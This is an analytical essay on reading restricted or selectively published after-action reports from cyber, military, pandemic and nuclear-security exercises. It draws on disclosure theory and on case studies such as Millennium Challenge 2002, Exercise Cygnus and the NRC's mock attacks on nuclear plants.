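His example is a seller of boxed apples who may be vague but can't lie. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples and know the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If the box has no label, they should conclude it's empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even when it's low.

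The same reasoning applies to Spain's "mid-range" score in Locked Shields 2026, since the Spanish Defence Staff presumably knew the exact figure. If "mid-range" covers sixth to eleventh place out of 16, a reader who follows Grossman would assume eleventh, because a government whose team came sixth would have said so. That assumption may be unfair to Spain, which could have withheld the score to respect CCDCOE's wish to play down the competition.

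Milgrom reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misstate them. He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

Milgrom's rule is useful for reading a short public summary, although it may not reveal much. After the 2018 Cyber Storm, CISA published two flattering percentages from its questionnaire, 99% and 98%. By the rule, no comparable question got more than 98%, which leaves almost any result possible. If CISA had published its ten best results and the tenth had been 60%, readers would have known that all the others were at or below 60%.

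### When silence could be ignorance

These arguments depend on readers knowing that the sender has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers can do.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. If shareholders can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and appear to have none. Shareholders can't assume that every silent manager is hiding a bad forecast, because some don't have one.

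It's possible to work out how bad the news is that a reader should infer. Suppose an exercise produces a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the organiser publishes it only if it looks better than silence would. Let *q* be the chance that the organiser never measured the score. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation for this kind of problem, adapted from one that Jung and Kwon published in 1988. If publishing costs nothing and the scores run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, it becomes:

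*q*(½ − *t*) = (1 − *q*) × *t*² ÷ 2

Here *t* is the average score that a rational reader expects after silence, which is also the lowest score that the organiser would publish. The solution is *t* = √*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*). Back on the scale of 0 to 100, it gives these results:

| Chance that the organiser never measured the score | Average score to expect after silence | Chance that a silent organiser is hiding a score |
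|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

We can check the 50% row with 1,000 hypothetical exercises. In 500 of them, nobody measured the score, and the true scores average 50. Of the other 500, about 207 scored below 41, with an average of about 21, and the organiser hid those scores. The average across all 707 exercises with no published score is 41.

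The top row is the case of Grossman's unlabelled box. A 1% chance that an organiser doesn't know the score is enough to let organisers who do know it hide the worst 9% of scores. If an organiser rarely measures anything, readers learn almost nothing from its silence.

When a result is missing from a public summary, outsiders should therefore ask whether the organiser is likely to have it. NERC had no observers in the utilities' control rooms during GridEx VII, so readers can infer very little about how long restoration took from the lack of restoration times in its report. E-ISAC probably has the messages in which companies first raised the alarm, so its silence about how long they took to do so is more suspicious. CISA has said publicly that a fuller report on the eighth Cyber Storm exists, so readers of the public version can be sure that CISA has more detailed findings, though not that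 they are damning.

### Other reasons for silence

An organiser may also have the result but withhold it for a legitimate reason, because publishing it could help an attacker, drive away a participant or break the law. In economists' models, a fixed cost of publishing leads people to withhold any result that isn't good enough to justify the cost. Bertomeu and colleagues assume instead that the cost varies and only the sender knows it. They treat having no result as an infinite cost. A legal ban on publishing a power station's weaknesses would act much like an infinite cost.

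In their model, the harm from disclosing a result can also depend on the result itself, which is probably common in exercises. The worst weakness an exercise uncovers is likely to be both the most embarrassing and the most useful to an attacker. An organiser who cares only about security might therefore withhold the same findings as one who cares only about its reputation, and outsiders couldn't tell from the omissions which motive was behind them.

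If the organiser decided before the exercise what it would publish, its silence about a team doesn't show that the team did badly. CCDCOE names the top three teams but doesn't publish any team's score, so its silence about a team shows only that the team wasn't in the top three. A government that announces its team's score only in good years reveals more, because its silence suggests a poor result.

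Readers don't seem naturally good at reasoning about what a report leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read exercise reports get a new one every year or two and seldom find out what the organiser withheld, so they have little chance to learn from experience. They may still do better than the experiment's players, since journalists and congressional staff are used to being told only part of a story.

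### Results that nobody collected

An organiser that doesn't want to publish a bad result can also avoid measuring it. Whether that works depends partly on the disclosure rules. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied companies that can test their own products in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, and found, paradoxically, that a seller will avoid testing and disclosing only if disclosure is mandatory.

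The reason is roughly that when disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result. The seller can't prove otherwise, so it may as well run the test and publish. If the law forces sellers to publish every test, buyers know that a silent seller hasn't tested. They don't hold the silence against the seller, so it can safely skip the test.

A law requiring NERC to publish every restoration time it measures during exercises might therefore encourage it to keep measuring none. Requiring NERC to both measure and publish them would avoid this problem. The comparison with sellers is imperfect, because measuring is much harder for NERC than for most sellers.

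Organisers also choose how hard the test is. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who picks a test in private, sees the result and then decides whether to reveal it. If the seller stays silent, buyers don't know which test the seller chose or whether it produced a result. Simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and sellers set the pass mark too low. Prices would reflect quality better if a regulator imposed a higher minimum standard.

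This is a fair description of an objective such as "exercise the response plan", which almost any organisation that takes part will meet. Passing such an easy test is weak evidence of readiness, whatever the organiser's reason for setting it. But the theory doesn't imply that organisers will choose worthless tests, because the sellers in the model prefer accurate and reliable tests to noisy ones, other things being equal. An exercise organiser may also choose easy objectives because it mainly wants to give people practice, in which case a low pass mark doesn't suggest a cover-up.

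### Reading a series of reports

Outsiders can learn more from several reports than from one, mainly by looking for things that would be hard for an organiser to arrange.

When a complaint recurs, as the one about secret information has in Cyber Storm, a reader can safely conclude that some participants had the problem each time. The reader can't tell from the repetition whether the problem has shrunk, or whether officials solved it for a while. The repetition is stronger evidence of a problem if the planners weren't looking for it.

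When a finding disappears from later summaries, readers should check whether the later exercise tested the same thing. They should also be wary of a trend whose starting year makes the results look better. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) analyses a sender who can hide low returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. An organiser could similarly start its chart after a bad exercise, though old reports make this easy to catch.

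A change in who takes part in an exercise can by itself produce a trend in the results. According to RTO Insider, GridEx VII had fewer organisations than any edition since 2013, and GridEx VIII then brought in more small ones. Suppose that 60% of large utilities and 20% of small ones contact their reliability coordinator in every exercise. With 200 large utilities and 50 small ones, the overall share is 52%. If 120 more small utilities join, it falls to 42%, even though neither group has changed its behaviour.

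NERC could solve this by giving separate figures for organisations that took part both times. Without those, readers can use participation figures to identify unsafe comparisons, but not to correct them. A change of scenario is even harder to allow for. If players restored power more slowly in an exercise with drones than in one without, the drones may fully explain the difference.

An organiser has little reason to invent a finding that makes it look bad, so outsiders can believe CISA's disclosure that nobody was sure which of its offices foreign governments should call. Findings that blame somebody else, such as the customers of cloud companies, deserve less trust. So do complaints about a shortage of resources, because an agency that wants a bigger budget benefits from making them. Even a genuine admission doesn't show how serious the problem was, or whether the organiser left out something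 worse.

**Recommendations reflected in later rules or budgets.** Readers can check whether later regulations and spending plans address a recommendation's subject. These documents are public, and somebody other than the exercise's planners usually has to approve them.

GridEx VI is a good test of how much an outsider can infer from a public summary. NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* (2022), which announced the exercise's report, includes a recommendation for the electricity industry and natural gas providers to coordinate more closely in both routine and emergency operations. The two industries depend on each other because many power stations burn gas, and gas companies need electricity to deliver it. If a utility short of power cuts off electricity to a gas compressor, it may also lose a power station.

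Less than two years later, in February 2024, FERC approved a revised reliability standard, EOP-011-4. It requires, among other things, that grid operators' emergency plans identify the gas facilities the grid depends on and give them priority for power when operators cut off customers. A reader who had only the exercise report and the standard might reasonably conclude that GridEx had led to a binding rule.

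The more likely cause is the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of Texans lost power and some utilities did cut off gas facilities that supplied power stations. FERC and NERC investigated and recommended protecting such facilities. They published their full report in November 2021, the same month as GridEx VI, and NERC revised the standard in a project responding to the investigation. GridEx may have added some support for the revision, or its participants may have raised the subject because they remembered the storm.

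The new standard is good evidence that regulators acted on the problem, but the dates alone can't show that they acted because of the exercise. To show that, an outsider would need something like a drafting document that cites GridEx, or a change to the draft that the storm investigation hadn't recommended. The standard's existence also doesn't show that it works. Somebody would have to check whether utilities have listed the right compressors, and whether those compressors keep running the next time operators have to cut off customers.

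## What restriction protects and what it costs accountability

Organisers could spare outsiders most of this guesswork by publishing their full after-action reports, but they have good reasons to withhold some details. Naming a weakness can help an attacker, and a company that fears publicity may stop admitting its failures. These reasons less clearly justify withholding whole documents for years, as governments did with the records of four exercises that later became public.

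### What an attacker gains

Suppose ten of 100 utilities have left a control system open to the internet, and an attacker wants to find one of the ten. An attacker who tries the utilities in random order will need about nine attempts on average, and each failed attempt might raise an alarm. A report that names the ten reduces this to one attempt. If the report gives only the number, the attacker still needs about nine attempts but has some assurance that the search is worth starting.

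The security argument for restriction is strongest when a finding describes an unrepaired fault and gives its location. Attackers use such faults when they know about them. In February 1998, intruders broke into American military computers in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called it the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a non-profit group that collects declassified records. The FBI traced it to two 16-year-old boys in California. Briefing slides in the US Department of Defense's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* attribute the break-ins to a "well-known vulnerability" in an operating system.

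The boys didn't need a secret report, because the flaw was already public and the Pentagon hadn't fixed it everywhere. According to the same slides, the knowledge behind a simulated attack on power systems the year before also came from public sources. Attackers can often learn in general terms how systems fail, but a full exercise report could show them where the weaknesses are, and organisers are right to protect that information.

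The argument for restriction is much weaker for findings about people and procedures. An attacker might gain a little from knowing that two agencies disagree about who is in charge, but can't use that to break into anything. The argument also no longer applies once somebody fixes the fault. An organiser could withhold a technical finding for a year and then release it, although some repairs take much longer. An organiser with an embarrassing finding also has a reason to keep describing the repair as unfinished.

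### What makes people speak frankly

Utilities take part in GridEx voluntarily. If a manager admits that a control room lost its backup site for six hours, a regulator could use the admission to fine the company, a customer could use it to sue, and a journalist could report it. A company that expects trouble for admitting failure can skip the next exercise or write itself an easier scenario. In a similar case in 2025, the oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings after the government abolished the legal protection for such meetings.

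Research in hospitals supports the argument. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors across eight hospital units. Units where staff felt able to talk about mistakes had more recorded errors, and she concluded that this was probably because they were more willing to report them. Eight units is a small sample, but if the same is true of exercises, a published table of failures by company might rank the most honest companies last.

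Aviation may offer a way around the problem. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. Pilots still report their mistakes because NASA protects their identities.

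The aviation example doesn't fully apply to exercises. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but most of Texas has only one grid operator, so removing the operator's name from a report wouldn't disguise it. For most utilities, though, the example supports withholding names but gives little reason to withhold the findings.

The National Transportation Safety Board publishes full reports on air crashes, but Congress has barred anyone from using them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for exercise reports would address companies' fear of being sued, though they might still worry about bad publicity.

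Organisers of multinational exercises can also argue that they have no right to publish another country's weaknesses. An ally that found its failures in another government's report might send a weaker team next time, or none. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of an ally leaving an exercise for this reason. The need for an ally's consent doesn't have to block a whole report. In 2021, a British health agency released several exercise reports with some passages blacked out, citing international relations as one of its grounds.

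### Reports that mainly reassure

The first argument against restriction is that organisers assess their own work. They will want support for the next exercise, and even honest staff may find it easier to notice success than failure.

Lee Clarke, a sociologist, studied a similar problem with emergency plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). His examples include oil companies' plans for cleaning up an enormous spill off Alaska and Cold War plans for evacuating American cities before a nuclear attack. Nobody had done these things on anything like the scale required, so the planners had little experience to draw on. Clarke called the plans "fantasy documents". They had little value as instructions, but they helped to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the organisations themselves that the danger was under control. He didn't think the planners were necessarily lying, and many of them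 probably believed what they wrote.

In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that officials often produce a "lessons learned" report to show that they have done something about a disaster, and may write it before anyone has had time to establish what went wrong. On this view, readers of any exercise report should ask what somebody now does differently because of it.

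Most public summaries don't show whether an exercise led to improvements. Electricity customers, who help pay for GridEx, can't tell whether it led to working backup links or only to two days of meetings. A legislator deciding whether to fund Cyber Storm has much the same problem, unless auditors ask for proof, as GAO did after the first Cyber Storm.

An organiser could reply that the people who matter can already check whether faults have been fixed. A utility knows whether it has replaced its own faulty radios, and it will lose money if they fail in a real attack. I find this convincing for faults within one company, but much less so for faults between organisations, such as confusion over who can order a blackout, because each organisation can reasonably expect another to fix them.

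Publication could also make the problem worse. Someone who knows journalists will read a report has more reason to make it reassuring, so a restricted report might be less of a fantasy document than a public one. Millennium Challenge provides some support for this.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American war game that combined simulated and live forces, and it wasn't mainly a cyber exercise. US Joint Forces Command, which tested new ways of fighting, ran it over three weeks that summer. It involved 13,500 people and cost $250 million. "Blue", a near-future American force, fought "Red", a country resembling Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red.

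Before the exercise, the head of the command, General Buck Kernan, told the public that it was "free play" and that Red could win. Van Riper attacked first, using couriers and lights instead of radio so that Blue couldn't intercept his orders. Van Riper's forces sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes, according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. The organisers refloated most of the ships and restricted what Red could do. Van Riper stepped down and wrote a critique.

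An email he had sent to colleagues leaked to the Army Times that August, and senior officers held press conferences to deny his charges. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), they claimed that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said, "I absolutely believe that it was not rigged."

The command's own analysis didn't support him. In its 752-page report, the command acknowledged that the organisers had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. But the public couldn't read the report for years (Zenko dates its release to 2010, Jones to 2012). Public accounts in the meantime included *Millennium Challenge 2002: Setting the Mark*, an article by one of the command's analysts (Myers, 2002).

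So officials were franker in a restricted report than in front of reporters, as defenders of restriction would predict. But restriction also let officials' public denials stand while the United States invaded Iraq. Even the restricted report was partly reassuring. US Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise a "major milestone" and the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

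Van Riper's critique, which is now public as the US Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), makes that realism hard to believe. He went through the constraints one by one and judged how much each should affect the assessment. Among them:

- The organisers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the minimum Blue needed to continue.
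- Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than it could have had, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.
- Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, so the organisers told Red to script a surrender on two.
- Blue's commander praised a planned raid as evidence that a new intelligence database worked. Control staff had supplied the information directly and later adjusted the story to fit the database.
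- Blue couldn't find Red's general, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

A reader of the official report could learn that the ending was scripted. But the critique is more useful to anyone deciding whether to buy the missiles or the database, because it identifies particular successes that nobody should have counted as evidence. It also gives an odd example of secrecy limiting an exercise, in which the organisers refused one request to use Red's chemical weapons because Blue's response would have required a higher classification than the exercise had.

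Van Riper's account is incomplete, because he couldn't see most of what Blue was doing, and biased, because he already distrusted the concepts under test. Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior officers involved, points out that real troops were waiting to practise a landing and had only a 36-hour window. Refloating the fleet was a reasonable way to avoid wasting their time, but it was misleading for officials to present the later results as a fair test.

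But the critique also corrects Zenko's claim that neither side could start an attack at night. Van Riper quotes a rule from 29 July that allowed Blue's ground forces, but not Red's, to start a fight at night.

Jones asked for the critique in 2013, when he worked at the National Security Archive, and received it 11 years later, after five government bodies had reviewed it. Reviewers blacked out parts about military plans, intelligence and vulnerabilities. There is no sign that releasing the rest has harmed anyone. Van Riper told Jones that officials could have released the redacted version the day after he wrote the critique. I doubt that, because an account of how to surprise an American fleet would have been sensitive a few months before a war in the same region, but the criticisms of the scripting would have been safe to publish at once.

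### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997, attackers from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, spent several days breaking into the military's computers with widely available tools. The exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, also included a simulated attack on the power grid and emergency telephone lines, which Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* describes as a tabletop game.

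The public got a muddled version the following April. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998), spokesman Kenneth Bacon disclosed the main result, that the exercise had found "a lot of work to do" on the security of unclassified systems. Asked about the grid, he said the military had learned that hackers could have a "dramatic impact" on it, but he didn't explain that the attack on the grid had been simulated.

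Journalists went further than the Pentagon's slides, which label the attack on the grid "Simulated", though based on an assessment of real weaknesses. Government Executive's *Demo shows hackers could cripple military networks* (1998) relayed a claim that the exercise had proved hackers could easily shut down the grid within days. The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reported that the team had secretly penetrated computers controlling the grid in several major cities.

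Secrecy made a weakness look better proven than it was. That can suit an organiser too, because an alarming story helps to secure funding. At the same briefing, Bacon announced that the department would spend $3.6 billion on computer security over several years. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) quotes a scholar who called the exercise "a myth that functions even without proof". One published sentence about what the attackers had and hadn't touched could have prevented much of this without helping real attackers.

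Of the four exercises, Eligible Receiver also offers the best argument for restriction. Richard Marshall, an NSA lawyer, told Security Magazine that he had to persuade government lawyers, and later the attorney general, that the exercise wouldn't publicly disclose any weaknesses. Without that assurance, it might not have taken place. Insiders heard the results quickly. The heavily redacted slides in the US Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* list briefings for senior commanders and a presidential commission within two weeks of the exercise, and one scheduled for the defence secretary a week later.

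They also took some action. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, credits the exercise with leading to the first joint command for defending military networks, in December 1998. By then the department had also been through Solar Sunrise, which, according to its own slides, confirmed the exercise's findings. If the same deficiencies were still there eight months after the exercise, knowing about them privately hadn't been enough to get them fixed quickly, although some of the changes needed would have taken longer than that anyway.

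The records became public partly because participants wanted them to. Martelle traced one successful freedom of information request to Michael Sare, the retired Navy captain who had led the attackers. Sare and a colleague hoped to use the exercise to teach the public about cyber weaknesses. The documents described a third phase that earlier accounts had missed, which included hostage-taking and a hijacked ship. Their release caused no apparent harm, and the systems involved were about twenty years old by then.

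### Exercise Cygnus

The British government held Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic, from 18 to 20 October 2016. Its report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. The government didn't publish the report. In a written parliamentary answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, the health department said it doesn't routinely publish exercise reports.

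Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, asked for the report in April 2020. His campaign's account, *A Timeline of Political Evasion* (Cygnus Reports), is hostile to the government, but it gives dates and includes rulings that the campaign lost. The department first rejected the request as too broad. It then delayed its decision on a narrower request four times, until the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates freedom of information, ordered it to respond. The health secretary published the report that October. According to *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report* (2020), by his lawyers, Leigh Day, it was identical to a copy that The Guardian had published in May, so the department had withheld the report for five months after it was available online.

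A health minister, Jo Churchill, told Parliament that this was the complete report and included all the lessons identified (Churchill (2021), in *Exercise Cygnus*). That may be true, but readers can't learn from the report what happened to the lessons. The department also held two papers, one on hospitals and one on social care, that the health service had written in response to Cygnus. Eight days after Churchill's answer, it refused to release them, saying that disclosure would inhibit frank advice. It later named Churchill as the minister whose opinion supported the refusal. The regulator ordered the papers' release in June 2021 (Leigh Day (2021), *Information Commissioner orders DHSC to disclose pandemic surge planning documents*).

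Officials gave several reasons for secrecy. The Cabinet Office wanted ministers to be able to explore lessons "with complete candour". The health service feared that patients who read about plans for rationing care would stay away from hospital. Public Health England cited national security when Qureshi's side asked how many pandemic exercises the agency had joined in five years, but later disclosed that it had joined 11.

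The regulator accepted part of this argument and let the Cabinet Office withhold summaries of the simulated emergency meetings. This suggests that candour can be a good reason to protect a record of what ministers said to each other, though it is a much weaker reason to protect a paper on how hospitals should cope.

The health department was cautious about publishing the report during the pandemic because it feared damaging the response. There is no sign that either the leak or the official version did so. Withholding the report may have done more damage. In *Lloyd*, an article for a local government magazine, Peters reported evidence to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that Cygnus's lessons had been kept secret from local government. Councils provide social care, so they were among those that most needed to know. The secrecy wasn't total, since at least one local emergency forum, in Essex, took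 part in the exercise and had its own report.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar series of exercises in 2019, ending with a functional exercise on 13–16 August. The exercise wasn't secret, and a month later a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) gave its dates and the fictional disease, a strain of bird flu that had begun to spread between people. The results were less accessible, as the cover of the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is marked "For Official Use Only".

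The New York Times obtained the draft and reported on it in March 2020, after the real pandemic had begun. According to HuffPost's summary, the exercise had shown that the country was unprepared, and the administration had then done little about many of the lessons. That criticism of the administration is a little harsh, since the draft was only three months old when the first American covid case appeared. Somebody requested the final version that May, and the US Department of Health and Human Services released it in September as *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). The release took about four months, compared with 11 years for Van Riper's critique, and again no harm is apparent.

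Crimson Contagion is also unusual because outsiders now have both the draft and the final report, and can compare them to see which criticisms the reviewers softened. They cannot do this for GridEx or Cyber Storm.

### How much four scandals can prove

| Exercise | Held | Findings reach the press | Government releases the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver | June 1997 | April 1998 | In part, by 2018 |
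| Millennium Challenge | July–August 2002 | August 2002 | Official report by 2012, critique in 2024 |
| Cygnus | October 2016 | May 2020 | October 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion | August 2019 | March 2020 | September 2020 |

These cases do not show that organisers usually hide bad results, or that publication is usually safe. We know about these records because somebody thought them worth years of effort, and nobody campaigns for the report of an exercise that went roughly as the organiser said it did. Van Riper complained in public, Sare wanted his team's work known, and two pandemic reports attracted interest when a pandemic arrived.

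The lack of known harm is also weaker evidence than it looks. Officials removed sensitive passages from the military records before releasing them, so those cases can't show what full publication would have done. Harm would be hard to detect anyway, because an attacker who learned something useful would be unlikely to say so. With only four exercises, finding no harm would be compatible with a true rate of harm as high as about 50%, even if the exercises had been picked at random and every harm were visible.

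The cases also test different arguments. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion simulated influenza pandemics, so the fear of helping an attacker hardly applies to them. Their reports are evidence about candour and embarrassment. The two military exercises did involve weaknesses that an enemy could use, but most of the details became public so late that these cases tell us little about the risk of publishing a cyber exercise's findings after six months.

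The cases are better evidence of restriction's harms than of its benefits. In each, an official record contained information that would have corrected a public claim or informed people who needed to know, and it could have come out much earlier without helping an enemy.

### Who else can read the full reports

Most of the arguments for keeping a report from the public don't apply to a congressional committee or an auditor, who can read it in private. American law largely allows this. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't authorise agencies to withhold records from Congress, though agencies generally apply this to committees and not to individual members. The protections for information about energy infrastructure (CEII) and for companies' voluntary submissions (PCII) also allow congressional committees and GAO to see the information.

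GridEx is harder to oversee because NERC is private, but FERC could demand its unpublished reports and a congressional committee could subpoena them. State regulators can usually require documents from the utilities they supervise. Companies fear regulators more than almost any other reader, though, so an auditor with no power to punish anyone, such as GAO, would be a better choice to review the reports.

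Signs that anyone uses these powers routinely are hard to find. GAO's Cyber Storm audit followed questions from two members of the House. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998) heard the head of the NSA testify on Eligible Receiver's findings a year after the exercise, when the public had only Bacon's outline and some exaggerated news stories. Committees may well have read other reports in private, but voters wouldn't necessarily know, so they can't count on that oversight.

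Overseers can also receive a report that leaves out what they need to know. In 2001, Joint Forces Command told Congress that an earlier exercise, Unified Vision, had corroborated one of its new concepts. Van Riper, who had also commanded the opposing side there, complained that the claim was untrue, according to Zenko. At one point the organisers had told him that all 21 of his buried missiles were destroyed, although Blue never knew where they were. A committee that read only the command's report would have had no reason to ask about the missiles. To learn about them, it would have needed the evaluators' notes or a conversation with the losing side.

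After Millennium Challenge, Van Riper gave six copies of his critique to the command's senior leaders and never heard back. Congress had ordered the exercise, so it also had good reason to want a copy.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compel people to hand over documents, and it used them to show how warnings had travelled inside government. Its *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) quotes a July 2019 letter in which Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, warned that the national risk assessment didn't properly capture how one emergency can set off another. The official responsible agreed that this was worth exploring. An auditor who saw that exchange at the time could have asked every few months what had come of it, but the inquiry read it only after the pandemic. The inquiry recommended that governments publish what they learn from exercises, and the UK Government (2025) has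 published an update on that recommendation.

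## Drills and security tests whose results are published

Some organisers of sensitive exercises routinely publish bad results. In the United States, federal officials grade emergency drills around nuclear power stations and name the local governments that fall short. The nuclear regulator also publishes how many mock attacks exposed a failure in a plant's defences, though not which plants failed. Newer arrangements in the UK and the European Union are looser, but they cover exercises more like GridEx and Cyber Storm, with thousands of players and no pass mark.

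### Emergency drills around nuclear power stations

Since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear plants have needed workable emergency plans for the people who live around them. Each plant rehearses its plans with the surrounding state and local governments every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, assesses the operator. FEMA assesses everyone who responds outside the plant, under the federal regulations cited in FEMA's *REP Program Manual*.

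Unlike many Cyber Storm observers, FEMA's evaluators don't work for the people they are watching. They apply criteria from FEMA's public *2023 Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2023), so a county knows beforehand what it has to show. For example, officials may need to make a decision about evacuation, warn residents promptly and check evacuees for contamination.

A Level 1 finding is a failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether the area could protect its residents. The responsible government normally has about four months to correct it, often by repeating that part of the drill. A Level 2 finding is less serious and can usually wait until the next full exercise.

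FEMA writes a final after-action report on each evaluated exercise, and its *Radiological Emergency Preparedness* page links to the collection. The reports cover each participating government separately, so residents can look up how their own county did. Most findings concern problems such as late warnings or confused briefings, which would be of little use to a saboteur.

FEMA can't close a reactor, but its findings can lead the NRC to do so. Under a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the NRC considers those findings along with its own and can respond with a notice of violation, a fine, an order or a shutdown. In 1983, the NRC voted narrowly to let Indian Point, north of New York City, keep running despite weaknesses in the surrounding counties' emergency plans.

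The grades have weaknesses too. Participants know the date well ahead and agree with FEMA beforehand on what they will demonstrate. Evaluators may also let participants correct mistakes on the spot. A good grade therefore shows that a county can follow its plan on a day it has prepared for. It is weaker evidence of how the county would cope at night with half its staff on holiday.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

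The NRC also tests whether each plant's guards could stop an armed attack. These results are harder to publish, because real attackers could use a detailed report to find weaknesses in the defences.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* explains how the tests worked in 2025. Inspectors first visit the site, study its defences and run tabletop drills on a model of the plant. They then design attacks aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. On a later visit, a mock adversary force carries out the attacks with simulated weapons. A second team of guards defends the plant while the normal shift continues to protect it from real intruders.

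At a power plant, the attackers try to destroy a *target set*, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the cooling water from spent fuel. At the two facilities that handle weapons-grade material, they may also try to steal it.

The NRC conducted 18 of these inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel facility. Each should have included two exercises, for a total of 36.

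| Result | What it means | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the approved strategy effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of a target set, but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The plant didn't show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly prevented inspectors from judging the result | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather (two) and a government shutdown (one) | 3 |

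Inspectors can rate an exercise "indeterminate" when equipment breaks, and also when guards stop the attackers by improvising in a way that conflicts with their training. An "effective" rating therefore requires more than stopping the attackers.

About 91% of the completed exercises were effective. Each site holds two exercises, so the three that fell short must have come from two or three of the 18 sites. That means 11% to 17% of the sites had at least one exercise that fell short, compared with about 9% of completed exercises.

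The NRC also gives the number of ineffective exercises for each year from 2018 to 2025: one, one, none, one, two, one, none and two. The rise from none in 2024 to two in 2025 is weak evidence that security got worse, because with an average of one a year, chance alone would produce two or more in about a quarter of years.

All eight of those failures resulted in "Green" findings, the NRC's label for very low security significance. It seems odd that a plant can fail to show an effective defence against armed attackers and receive the mildest label. There may be a good explanation, such as a single guard's mistake that the plant corrected at once. But readers can't tell from the definition of "ineffective" how close the attackers came to causing a release of radiation, and the NRC keeps the details private.

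It also withholds the attack scenarios and the names of the plants that did badly. The only plant it names in its account of the 2025 mock attacks is River Bend, where the shutdown and an unplanned outage delayed the inspection until early 2026. Outsiders can learn a little about individual plants from a public list on the NRC's website, which separates security findings of very low significance from more serious ones.

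### What a count can and can't show

According to the same report, 26 cybersecurity inspections at power plants in 2025 produced 41 findings, about two-thirds of all security findings there. Cybersecurity has had the most findings since these inspections began in 2022, and the NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

These are inspections rather than exercises, but they are a useful precedent for GridEx. Every year, a regulator publishes the number of cyber weaknesses it found in some of the country's most sensitive infrastructure, without identifying the plants or describing the weaknesses.

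A falling count could reflect less thorough inspections as well as better security. Across all types of security inspection, findings fell by 48% between 2024 and 2025, from roughly 123 to 64, while the number of inspections fell by only 10%. Plants may have improved, but in June 2025 the NRC also told its inspectors to check only the minimum number of items unless a plant was performing badly, which probably led them to find fewer problems. The NRC attributes part of the fall to its new approach to inspections.

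The mock attacks are also about to change. In February 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) asked the NRC's commissioners to approve revisions, citing outside feedback and a presidential order to reform the agency. The commissioners agreed to give plants a larger part in planning and running the exercises. After 2028, the NRC plans to stop running them itself and instead observe a single exercise that the plant conducts.

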